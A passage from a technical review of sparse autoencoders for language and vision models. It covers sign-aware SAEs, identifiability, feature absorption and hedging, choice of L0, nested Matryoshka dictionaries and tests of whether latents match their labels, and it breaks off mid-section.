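The language-model tests used activations from the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream (the running sum that passes from layer to layer) of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. The table shows how a sign-aware SAE with 16,384 latents differs from Gated SAEs of the same width and twice the width at an L0 of 64. The dead-latent columns are in percentage points.

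| Activations | Explained variance, same width | Dead latents, same width | Explained variance, double width | Dead latents, double width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP | +0.017 | −48 | +0.016 | −74 |
| Pythia-1B, attention | −0.008 | −26 | −0.008 | −35 |
| Pythia-1B, residual | +0.0001 | −2 | +0.0005 | −54 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP | +0.013 | −52 | +0.022 | −82 |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention | −0.006 | −57 | −0.007 | −62 |
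| SmolLM3-3B, residual | −0.002 | +10 | −0.001 | −41 |

A signed SAE matching a non-negative one of twice its width is weaker evidence of fragmentation than it appears, because the wider Gated SAEs used little of their extra width. On Pythia-1B's MLP output, the rates of dead latents imply about 8,600 live latents in the Gated SAE whether it had 16,384 or 32,768 in total, compared with about 16,350 in the sign-aware SAE. Much of the advantage there may therefore come from keeping latents alive. A two-sided latent is less likely to die because inputs far enough out in either direction make it fire.

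Negative values alone don't explain the gain either. With 32,768 latents on the same activations, AbsTopK had no dead latents but explained 0.666 of the variance, compared with 0.711 for the Gated SAE, which had 74% dead latents, and 0.741 for the sign-aware SAE. AbsTopK learns its encoder rows separately, while the two gated designs use their dictionary directions as encoder rows, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of allowing negative values.

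The sign-aware design can also fail badly in training. On SmolLM3-3B's residual stream, the version with 32,768 latents had an average explained variance of −0.006 at an L0 of 64, about the same as always guessing the mean. Every other design scored at least 0.99. The worst run, at a lower L0, had an explained variance of −4.3.

Wieciech and colleagues traced the failure to learning the thresholds. They kept the thresholds fixed for the first 80,000 of 450,000 steps, and in the runs that failed, the error typically jumped within about ten steps of when the thresholds began to be learned. All 12 further tests without resets also collapsed. Three used the original settings, and nine used a shorter waiting period, no waiting period or a weaker auxiliary loss. Many of the half-width trial runs also became unstable, so width was not the only cause.

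The remedy was to reset a dead latent's thresholds whenever training revived it. No run with resets collapsed, although reconstruction got markedly worse during four of 16 full-width trials. Training on the other five sets of activations had no such trouble, even without resets. However, removing the auxiliary loss left about 98% of latents dead on Pythia-1B's MLP output.

### Whether the two ends are opposites

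The example of "man" and "woman" suggests that the two sides of a signed latent have opposite meanings. Wieciech and colleagues tested this on 150 sign-aware latents that fired in both directions. Two language models read unlabeled text examples from each side, described them and classified how the two sides were related.

The judges reached a consensus on 135 latents and found a clear opposition in only 2 of them. One of these had countable, concrete plural nouns on one side and abstract plurals on the other. The judges found the two sides unrelated for 64% of latents, about the same as for sides paired at random (65%). The rates were similar for AbsTopK latents (59%) and nearly antipodal pairs from Gated SAEs (63%).

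The judges identified all four clear antipodal examples in a calibration set, but they recognised two sets of text from the same side of one latent as related only 75% of the time. Both judges could make at least partial sense of both sides of only 36% of the signed latents. Even so, the test gives little support to the idea that SAEs often split axes with nameable opposites into separate latents.

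Training doesn't specifically favor such opposites. Putting any two features on one axis can save a latent if they rarely occur together and their directions are far enough apart. Suppose two equally important features never occur together and the cosine c between their directions is zero or negative. Rebuilding both from a single signed direction then loses a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their squared length. The loss is zero for exactly opposite directions, a quarter for directions 120 degrees apart and a half for directions at right angles. Training a narrow SAE may produce such pairs despite some loss, because sharing an axis frees a latent for something else.

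Whether two non-negative latents are wasteful therefore depends on the features. If the model varies one quantity along a line, the second latent takes up an extra dictionary entry, and a reader may not notice that the two are related unless they compare the directions. If the latents stand for separate features, merging them into one signed latent loses information. Suppose the directions for "man" and "woman" are 120 degrees apart and a sentence mentions both. Two non-negative latents can represent the sum as (1, 1), but one signed latent has no value that means "both". If the directions were exactly opposite, the two features would cancel in the activation vector, and no SAE could distinguish "both" from "neither".

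Signed latents did better at steering the model. Wieciech and colleagues set each latent to a high positive value and then to a strongly negative one, and scored how the model's next-token predictions changed, from 1 if the two changes were exactly opposite to −1 if they were the same. Sign-aware latents averaged 0.83, and AbsTopK latents scored about as well or better. Random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49, and the nearly antipodal Gated pairs between −0.38 and −0.71. A signed latent can thus push the model's predictions in opposite directions even when the texts that activate its positive and negative sides have no obvious relation.

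### Matches that ignore the sign

A common way to check an SAE against known features is to match each feature to the dictionary direction with the largest absolute cosine similarity. The absolute value treats a direction and its opposite as equally good matches, but a non-negative latent fires for only one of them.

Bal, an independent researcher, tested how often this matters in the toy model that represents 22 of its 32 features in eight dimensions. For each of the 22, Bal presented inputs with only that feature active and checked whether the matched latent fired. Bal then tested the latent in two ways:

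- Ablation sets the latent to zero while the feature is present. The feature's output should drop, and the other outputs should barely change.
- Steering forces the latent to a fixed value while the feature is absent. The feature's output should rise.

Both tests measure specificity, the change in the intended feature divided by the average change in the others. For a TopK SAE with k = 4, median specificity under ablation was 168.8. For a much worse SAE with k = 13, it was exactly zero, because most of its matched latents never fired. Bal then made training fully repeatable, retrained both SAEs, and this time counted only matches with a cosine of at least 0.90.

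| SAE | Never fired, first run | Never fired, second run |
|---|---|---|
| k = 4 | 2 of 22 matches | 2 of 22 matches |
| k = 13 | 17 of 22 matches | 3 of 18 matches above 0.90 |

Bal's abstract says the 17 passed the 0.90 threshold, but most of them can't have. In the first experiments, only about 11% of the 22 features passed at k = 13, and Bal names only one of the 17 as passing, with a cosine of 0.92. In the second run, 18 of the 22 features passed. Bal attributes this change to the repeatable procedure producing different weights, but the change is far larger than the earlier variation between random seeds. The result for the good SAE is more reliable.

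Its two failures were almost perfect matches, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998. In both cases, two of the toy model's features pointed in opposite directions, and one latent was the closest match for both. Latent 78, for example, fired every time feature 1 was present, with an ablation specificity of 535, but never for the opposite feature, feature 8. Better training can't make a ReLU latent fire for both features.

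This is partly due to the matching rule. Another latent may point the right way and fire for feature 8, but it would not be chosen if its absolute cosine were slightly lower than the matched latent's. Matching by signed cosine would suit a non-negative code better.

A latent can also point the right way and still never fire because TopK always selects other latents instead. Bal treats this as a separate cause, typical of poor SAEs. The clearest case in the second run had a cosine of 0.924 and was so close to both the 0.90 threshold and the TopK cut-off that small rounding differences changed how it was classified. It counted as a match that never fired under Windows but didn't count under Linux. A rule that respects the sign would not catch this failure, since the direction is correct. Detecting it requires running the encoder to see whether the latent fires.

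The antipodal cases also show that a latent can steer a feature it can't detect. Bal found five cases where ablation did nothing because the latent was already zero, but steering worked, with specificities between 143 and 310. Steering gave the latent a negative value, which its encoder can never produce, and subtracting the latent's direction in this way switched the feature on. Bal's first steering code mistakenly always pushed in the positive direction, so it measured an effect of exactly zero on a test case where the match pointed the other way.

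Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 hand-written concepts. Only seven concepts matched a latent closely enough, and one of those latents never fired for its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in language models.

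## How the reward for sparsity can select the wrong features

Sparsity is supposed to pick the right code out of the infinitely many that fit an activation vector. It does so under certain conditions, but language models probably violate several of them. A dictionary that misdescribes the model can then score better on the training objective because it has fewer active latents, a smaller reconstruction error or both.

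### When the sparsest code is the right one

Suppose we know the dictionary, and two different codes, each with at most k active latents, reconstruct the same vector exactly. Their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries, and the dictionary maps it to zero. This is impossible if every set of 2k dictionary directions is linearly independent, so in that case a vector has at most one code with k or fewer active latents.

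Real SAEs leave some error, so they need the stronger condition that O'Neill and colleagues' theorem also assumed, that the dictionary roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes. With D for the dictionary matrix, the exact form, called the restricted isometry property, is

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some δ well below 1 and every vector z with few non-zero entries. If this holds for up to 2k entries, two codes that both rebuild an input to within a distance ε differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ).

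Learning the dictionary also requires features to occur in varied combinations. If two features always appear together in the same proportion, the data contain only their sum, and no method can separate them. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, require that each latent is sometimes the only one that two inputs share. Inputs with the same active latents lie in a flat patch of activation space, and two patches that share only one latent meet along that latent's direction, which identifies it. The latents' strengths must also vary enough for the inputs to fill out each patch.

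They prove that, under these conditions, two SAEs trained separately on the same data have nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the latents. Both SAEs must reconstruct the data well and satisfy the isometry property on the combinations of latents that actually occur.

The need for good reconstruction is a serious limitation. The TopK SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M have an average squared error of 0.166 on inputs of length 1, so ε is about 0.41. Even with δ = 0, the bound above would let two codes for such an input differ by 0.81, almost the length of a code.

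Hierarchical features violate the variety condition. Any two tokens that share the feature "lion" also share "starts with L", so "lion" is never the only feature they have in common.

### A guarantee for extremely sparse features

Two training runs can agree and both be wrong. Cui and colleagues instead ask when an SAE recovers the model's true features. They assume that:

- the features are independent, never negative and almost always zero
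- no two feature directions have a positive dot product
- the SAE is the simplified kind discussed earlier (shared weights, no biases, no L1 penalty) and has at least as many latents as there are features.

As the probability that a feature is absent approaches 1, the true directions become an optimal solution. If the SAE has exactly as many latents as features, this solution is unique, apart from the order of the latents.

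These assumptions are far from what people expect of a language model. In the limit, an input almost never has more than one active feature, while SAEs on language models typically use dozens of latents per token. The second assumption also limits superposition, because n dimensions can contain at most 2n directions with no positive dot products between them. A 4,096-entry activation vector could therefore represent at most 8,192 such features, and many SAEs have more latents than that.

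When features are denser, some can disappear from the code. Cui and colleagues give an example with three active features whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and whose strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE's code is (0.3, 0, 0), so two of the three features are missing from it. Cui and colleagues propose weighting the reconstruction error, with smaller weights on the entries of the activation vector that mix more features, and report that this makes the latents more interpretable.

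### A stable dictionary with ambiguous codes

Even if every training run finds the same dictionary, the runs may use it differently. Take four unit-length directions in three dimensions:

- a = (0.6, 0, 0.8)
- b = (−0.6, 0, 0.8)
- c = (0, 0.6, 0.8)
- d = (0, −0.6, 0.8)

The vector (0, 0, 1.6) equals both a + b and c + d. The codes (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) have the same error, L0 and L1 norm, so the objective is equal for both. Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that some dictionaries leave so much ambiguity that, for any continuous sparse encoder, a second one achieves the same accuracy but activates different latents on some inputs.

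To measure this on real activations, they trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and k = 40 from different random starting points and matched the latents between each pair of SAEs. The table shows the results on Pythia-160M. Support overlap is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either. For the last column, a separate solver, orthogonal matching pursuit, computed the codes using each trained dictionary.

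| SAE | Squared error | Cosine similarity of dictionaries | Support overlap, own encoder | Support overlap, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK with isometry penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| The same with a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK SAEs share only about 23 of their 40 active latents on a typical input. The amortisation gap can't be the whole explanation, because the solver's codes agreed even less than the encoders' did. The isometry penalty, which pushes directions that are active together closer to right angles, made the solver's codes more consistent but the dictionaries slightly less alike. This fits the claim that code stability and dictionary stability are separate. However, the penalty made the encoder's codes less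 consistent on this model. The design with the lowest error was also the least stable.

### Absorption

The reward for sparsity could select the wrong features even if every training run learned the same ones. Suppose a model has a feature for "starts with L" and another for "lion", at right angles to each other and both of strength 1. Out of 1,000 tokens, 250 start with L, and 50 of those are "lion".

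The correct dictionary has one direction for each feature. An alternative dictionary keeps the direction for "starts with L" but replaces the second direction with the sum of the two, scaled to length 1. The second latent alone then represents "lion", at a value of 1.41, and the first latent fires on L words except "lion".

| | Correct dictionary | Alternative dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents on "lion" | 2 | 1 |
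| Active latents on any other L word | 1 | 1 |
| Active latents over 1,000 tokens | 300 | 250 |
| L1 norm over 1,000 tokens | 300 | 271 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The alternative is sparser by both measures and reconstructs just as well, so training favours it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this failure absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general feature.

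A ReLU encoder can easily produce the gap. If the general latent's encoder row is the "starts with L" direction minus the "lion" direction, the latent's activation is 1 on other L words and 0 on "lion". This requires the encoder row to differ from the dictionary direction. If the two were tied, as in the SAEs of Cunningham and colleagues, the activation would be 1 on "lion" too. Tying them would block this solution, but it would also remove the encoder's main way to compensate for overlapping directions.

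Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect with four features at right angles to one another in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature fired only if another did, at the rates used above, the SAE learned the absorbing solution for that pair but still recovered the other two features.

### Absorption in language models

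Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real SAEs using the first letter of a token, which is known for every token. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, and compared it with the SAE latent whose encoder row was closest to it in direction. Most of the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public set for Gemma 2 models. None performed as well as the probes. Latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to miss many cases but rarely fire wrongly, while those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to miss few cases but often fire wrongly.

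In one SAE on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 seems to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although a "starts with S" probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead. Its dictionary direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

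Two interventions show that the model uses this contribution. Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other latent did. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from latent 1085's dictionary direction, setting the latent to zero had no significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the width or L0 did not eliminate it. The gaps are hard to notice because people usually interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly. Someone who does this for latent 6510 sees many words that start with S and has no reason to look for "short".

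First letters form an unusually clean hierarchy, so we can't infer from these results how often absorption affects vaguer concepts. Absorption matters most for anyone who wants to use a single latent as a detector. For example, a latent for deceptive behaviour could fail to activate on some instances that nobody would find without independent labels.

### Why an optimal dictionary cannot keep a hierarchy

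Dorrell shows that in an optimal solution to the L1 objective, no latent fires only when another latent is active. The result assumes the same ideal encoder as Dorrell's account of antipodal pairs.

A short calculation shows why. Let z_L and z_lion be the two latents' values, with directions d_L and d_lion at an angle θ. For a small ε, we can move some of the general feature into the specific latent without changing the reconstruction:

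z_L d_L + z_lion d_lion = (z_L − ε z_lion) d_L + z_lion (d_lion + ε d_L)

The first value falls by ε z_lion. The new second direction is slightly too long, by a factor of about 1 + ε cos θ. Shrinking it back to length 1 therefore raises the second value by about ε z_lion cos θ. The sum of the two values falls by

ε z_lion (1 − cos θ)

which is positive unless the directions are identical. The move requires z_L to be positive whenever z_lion is, since otherwise z_L − ε z_lion would be negative. If "lion" sometimes fired without "starts with L", the non-negativity constraint would block it.

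The sparsity penalty keeps falling until the general latent reaches zero on some "lion" input. If the two features always have the same relative strength, the general latent reaches zero on all "lion" inputs at once, and absorption is complete. If their relative strength varies, the general latent can keep firing weakly on the "lion" inputs where its feature is strongest.

Dorrell tested the condition on a ReLU SAE for GPT-2 Small. None of the roughly 14 million ordered pairs of sufficiently active latents (3,700 latents in all) violated it on the type of text used for training. Some pairs did violate it on French and German Wikipedia, on code, and on activations from other layers. One latent that detects French loan words in English fires widely on French text, including every time a certain grammatical latent fires.

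Passing the test on familiar text is weak evidence that an SAE is near an optimum, because a pair of latents can satisfy the condition with a single strong activation of one without the other. The failures on other data are more informative, and suggest that a check that takes little compute could warn users when an SAE's dictionary does not suit their data.

### Splitting and the limit of very wide dictionaries

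In wider SAEs, several narrower latents often replace a latent for a broad concept, which is called feature splitting. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a wider SAE, separate latents for digits, letters and encoded ASCII characters replaced it. In Dorrell's account, splitting is another way to satisfy the same condition, since latents that never fire together can't form a hierarchy. Absorption is then a kind of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others".

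Chanin and colleagues consider ordinary splitting mostly harmless. One Gemma Scope SAE has a latent for lowercase l at the start of a token and another for uppercase L. Both are easy to identify, and either the pair or a single latent might be more useful, depending on the purpose. To detect such cases, they train a classifier on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on, and look for a jump in accuracy. For L, adding the second latent improves accuracy substantially.

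That reply is convincing when a concept splits into two or three recognisable parts. It is less convincing when dozens of word latents have each taken over one case, because a reader then has to find all of them to recover the concept. A split can also mislead someone about the model. The lack of a general base64 latent in a wide SAE is no evidence that the model lacks a general base64 feature, because the objective would favour splitting whether or not the model has one.

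The reward for sparsity can also merge features that have no hierarchical relation. Representing three colours and three shapes separately takes six latents, two of which are active on each coloured shape. If nine latents each represent one combination, such as "red triangle", only one is active on each shape. If the features are at right angles and have strength 1, this reduces the L1 norm of the code from 2 to 1.41. For an input with 50 such features, a single latent whose direction matches the input would reduce the norm from 50 to about 7.

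This pressure leads towards a dictionary with a direction for every input, which Gao and colleagues warned about. Dorrell shows that such a dictionary is an optimal solution if width is unlimited. Points on the same ray from the baseline b_dec can share one latent, and points within a distance λ of the baseline need none, where 2λ is the penalty's coefficient. In a small test, an SAE with 30 latents trained on cross-shaped data used only four, one for each arm.

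Practical SAEs are far from this limit, since they train on billions of activation vectors and have at most millions of latents. But the limit does imply that widening a dictionary doesn't bring it steadily closer to the set of features the model uses.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A dictionary with too few latents can learn an incorrect direction even without a sparsity penalty. Suppose the SAE has a latent for "starts with L" but none for "lion", which accounts for one in five L words. If the latent's dictionary direction is the correct one for the general feature, the squared error is 1 on "lion" and 0 on the other L words, an average of 0.2. Adding 0.2 of the "lion" direction changes the error to 0.64 on "lion" and 0.04 on the others, which lowers the average to 0.16.

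In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) find that when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features and the features are correlated, it mixes parts of correlated features into the same latent. This hedging occurs both in toy models and in SAEs on language models, and is stronger in narrower SAEs. They argue that language-model SAEs almost certainly meet both conditions, and they suspect that hedging is a main reason why SAEs do worse than classifiers trained with labels.

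Widening the dictionary should reduce hedging, but it encourages splitting. There may be no width that avoids both, particularly if a language model has many rare features that correlate with common ones.

### When L0 is too low or too high

An SAE can also hedge when it has enough latents but cannot activate enough of them at once. If an input has eleven active features and the code allows only five active latents, training can reduce the reconstruction error by mixing the omitted features into the directions of the latents that fire.

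*Sparse but Wrong* tests this with BatchTopK SAEs on artificial data with known features. In the smallest test, five features were each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. The latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a component of feature 0, which was positive when feature 0 was positively correlated with the other features and negative when the correlation was negative.

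Negative correlations could be a bigger problem in practice, because most topics in language exclude most others. The paper gives the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a small negative Harry Potter component.

A larger test had 50 features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one with the true directions had an error of 4.88. According to a theorem in the paper's appendix, when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so starting training closer to it doesn't help.

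This weakens the usual way of comparing SAEs, in which researchers plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower curve. At an L0 below the true value, this plot would rank the correct SAE below a wrong one. Much of the evidence for TopK and JumpReLU over plain ReLU comes from these comparisons.

Too high an L0 also causes mixing, but it did less damage. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, whereas at 5 all of them were affected. It also looks safer to start training at a high L0 and lower it than to do the reverse. SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features, while those that started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many wrong ones.

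To find the right L0 without knowing the features, the paper proposes measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of dictionary directions. Latents that contain pieces of the same features overlap more, so the average should be lowest where there is least mixing. In the toy model, the minimum fell at the true L0. An earlier version of the paper used a related measure based on how strongly activations project onto dictionary directions that should be inactive. On one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this earlier measure rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Small sets of latents also worked best as classifiers at roughly that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so the researchers conclude that most are too sparse.

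The case against a very low L0 is strong, but the figure of 200 is less certain. The cosine measure favors features at right angles, as all the toy features are, but features in a language model may overlap for good reasons. On Gemma, the earlier measure also had a long, nearly flat region instead of a clear minimum. In the first-letter experiments, Gemma Scope latents were cleanest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. There may be no single correct value, since at an L0 of 750 on Gemma some latents seemed to become purer while others became more mixed.

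### Nested dictionaries

The best-known response to absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, the nested design mentioned earlier. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the SAE is trained to reconstruct its input well from the first m_1 latents alone, from the first m_2 alone, and so on, where m_1 < m_2 < … < m_n and m_n is the full width. The sizes can be fixed or vary randomly between batches. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explains that this encourages the early latents to represent general features and the later ones to specialise.

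In the "lion" example, suppose the latent for "starts with L" belongs to the smallest dictionary and the one for "lion" does not. Turning off the general latent on "lion" still lowers the L1 norm by 0.59, but the smallest dictionary then reconstructs nothing on that token, and its squared error rises from 1 to 2. Absorption therefore increases the total loss unless the sparsity penalty is very strong. If both latents belong to the smallest dictionary, however, nesting does nothing to reduce the incentive for absorption.

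The smallest dictionary is also a very narrow SAE, so hedging should affect it most. Its "starts with L" latent can reduce the error by including some of the "lion" feature, as in the earlier calculation. *Feature Hedging* proposes a modified Matryoshka SAE for this reason.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) reports that on the SAEBench tests for Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and splitting than other designs, with competitive reconstruction. The Matryoshka SAEs' results held steady or improved as width increased. This is good evidence that changing the objective works better than adjusting width or L0, though the latents can still be redundant and vary between runs.

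Martin-Linares and Ling tried to isolate the latents that are consistently useful. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 latents and selected those in its smallest dictionary that contributed most to the model's next-token predictions. They then copied the selected encoder rows into a new SAE, froze them and repeated the process. After seven rounds, 197 latents had been selected in both of the last two. SAEs that reused their encoder rows did better on several SAEBench measures. But each round kept the previous selection's encoder rows, so this doesn't show that independent training runs would find the same latents.

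### Fragmented concepts in images

Absorption leaves gaps in the set of words that a latent detects. A vision model divides an image into small square patches and computes an activation vector for each, so the gaps can be visible in the image. An SAE latent for grass may fire on some patches of a lawn but not on neighbouring ones, where other latents fire instead.

Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, trace part of this to the standard loss's assumption that patches are independent. The loss adds up each patch's error and sparsity penalty separately, so shuffling the patches would not change the total. It therefore does not favour a latent that covers a whole region over one that covers scattered pieces. Real activations are not independent. In the image model DINOv2, a patch's true neighbours predict its activation better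 than random patches from the same image do.

An alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits each patch's code into two sparse parts. An encoder predicts the first part from the neighbouring patches, and the loss keeps it smooth by penalising differences between neighbours. The second part represents what remains, such as edges and small objects, and the loss encourages it to differ between neighbours.

The researchers compared Spatial-SAE with standard SAEs on 300 settings of artificial data with known concepts. The table shows the share of settings in which Spatial-SAE did better.

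| Activation function | Matching of active latents to true concepts (F1) | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 85% | 0% |
| TopK | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK | 100% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 100% | 100% |

For three of the four activation functions, better concepts came with worse reconstruction, the same tradeoff that *Sparse but Wrong* found at low L0. JumpReLU was the exception, so the tradeoff is not inevitable.

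On DINOv2, each concept's best TopK latent reached 65.4% of a linear probe's F1 score on average, up from 57.5% for the standard SAE. Concept detection also improved with the other three activation functions. Reconstruction worsened most for fine detail that varies between patches.

Some of this improvement may come from the encoder, which sees neighbouring patches while the standard one sees only its own. On artificial data, Mencattini and colleagues separated the encoder's effect from that of the spatial penalty by training the same two-part design without the penalty. Adding the penalty raised F1 by up to 6.9 percentage points. They deliberately avoided sampling the data from their own model, but they did give it spatial structure, which favours a method that looks for such structure. A smoothness penalty suits concepts that span many patches, such as lawns and ceilings, better than concepts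 that occupy a single patch, which is why the second part of the code is necessary.

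## Tests of whether a sparse latent means what its label says

The label "starts with S" describes most of latent 6510's firings well. It describes the latent's zeros less well, since the latent is zero on "short", and we can't tell from the label whether Gemma-2-2B uses the same feature. People often treat these three questions as one when they call a latent interpretable, but each needs separate evidence.

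### What a label can claim

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The code is sparse | A count of non-zero latents |
| The latent fires in a pattern that people can describe | Predictions from the description, checked on new text at weak and strong activations |
| The latent matches a feature that the model uses | Interventions on the model, and the same tests on random directions, untrained models and other training runs |
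| A zero means the feature is absent | Independent labels for the feature, and a count of the cases that the latent misses |

The threshold and the sparsity penalty control only how many latents fire. Whether a latent fires when its feature is present and stays at zero otherwise is easy to test on artificial data, where the true features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair each latent with its best-matching feature and compute precision, the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall, the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. Recall is the relevant measure for zeros because it falls when the latent is zero even though the feature is present.

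A latent's zeros can be almost always correct even when its recall is poor. Suppose a feature is present on one token in 1,000 and its latent is active on half of those tokens. Only about one zero in 2,000 is then wrong, because the feature is nearly always absent. But someone who uses the latent to detect the feature will miss half of its occurrences.

### Ratings and interventions in the early work

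Bricken and colleagues ran the first large human test in 2023. An annotator scored latents and neurons out of 14 without knowing which was which, using examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. Strong activations fitted their labels better than weak ones. For example, the Arabic latent fired almost only on Arabic script when its value was high, and most of its firings on other text were weak.

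In 2024, Templeton and others found the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, using a language model as the rater. When a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was strongly active, the text was nearly always about the bridge, but when it was weakly active, the text was often only loosely related. Labels checked only on the strongest examples may therefore not fit many of the latents active on a given token.

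Both groups also changed the latents and watched the model's output. Holding the Arabic latent at a high value made the one-layer model write Arabic script, and holding the bridge latent at ten times its normal maximum made Claude claim to be the bridge. These interventions show that the dictionary directions affect the output as their labels suggest. They are weaker evidence of how the model uses these directions at ordinary strengths, since no normal input produces values that high.

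### Latents that recur in larger dictionaries

Some of the best recent evidence in favour of SAEs comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds each vector from at most K features out of a much larger stock. They prove that if every combination of K features occurs, with enough variety in the strengths, any other dictionary that reconstructs every vector exactly needs at least as many active latents per input as the true one. If the other dictionary has fewer directions, it must sometimes use at least twice as many at once.

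A dictionary that is too small for all the features should still learn the most common ones correctly. Peng and colleagues explain this with the example of a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day. One word for the pair would save space, but describing a tree alone would then require a second word meaning "without the pavement". Separate words work better if the two sometimes appear apart.

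Peng and colleagues tested the theory's three predictions on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. They used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector.

- Latents in small SAEs should reappear in larger ones. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes.
- SAEs trained on different data should share latents. Across pairs of SAEs trained on five kinds of text, 26% to 59% of latents matched. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%.
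- Large SAEs should contain both general and specific latents. On hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest sizes. Some general latents disappeared as the SAE grew and came back when it grew further.

The general latents can return despite Dorrell's result that an optimal dictionary can't keep a hierarchy, because Dorrell's objective penalizes any amount of activation, while the theory here only limits how many latents can be active. If K is large enough for both "lion" and "starts with L" to be active, merging them has no benefit.

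These results make it unlikely that SAE latents are accidents of one training run. They don't show that the model uses the latents, because regularities in the text could also produce the same directions in every dictionary. Hierarchies also violate the requirement that all combinations occur, as they did in the work of Nelson and colleagues, but a further theorem extends the result about small dictionaries to hierarchies.

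### Known features that SAEs fail to find

Korznikov and colleagues tested directly whether SAEs recover known features. They built 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active in each vector. Each SAE had the correct number of latents and the correct L0, so a failure could not be due to the wrong width or sparsity.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a dictionary direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When feature frequencies had a long tail, as they probably do in language, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%.

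The percentages for the long tail understate how many feature occurrences the SAEs captured, because the SAEs found almost exclusively the common features. Feature frequencies ranged from one input in 16 to about one in 300,000. If the recovered features were exactly the most common, 8% of the features would account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and 43% would account for nearly 99%. The recovery of mostly common features fits the prediction that SAEs learn those first, but it also means that an SAE could still miss a rare but dangerous feature.

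Differences in feature frequency can't explain the failures when all features were equally common. The theory of Peng and colleagues doesn't cover those SAEs either, because it applies to dictionaries whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible. The true dictionary could reconstruct everything, so the best possible error was zero, but these SAEs missed a third of the variance. Real training may fail in the same way.

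The artificial problem may be harder than the real one because its features interfere more. With 20 features of strength 1 active in 100 dimensions, interference on a typical detector has a standard deviation of about 0.45. With 160 active in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, it would be about 0.26 if the directions were random. But the artificial problem is also easier in that its features are independent, so Korznikov and colleagues ran the same four designs on SynthSAEBench, whose features are correlated. At an L0 of 100, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest dictionary direction was 0.83 for TopK and between 0.38 and 0.50 for the other three designs.

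### SAEs with random parts

No one knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests can tell a trained SAE from one that is partly random. They trained three handicapped versions of each design on 500 million tokens:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the dictionary directions are random and never change.
- In the soft-frozen version, each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
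- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder rows are random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the dictionary.

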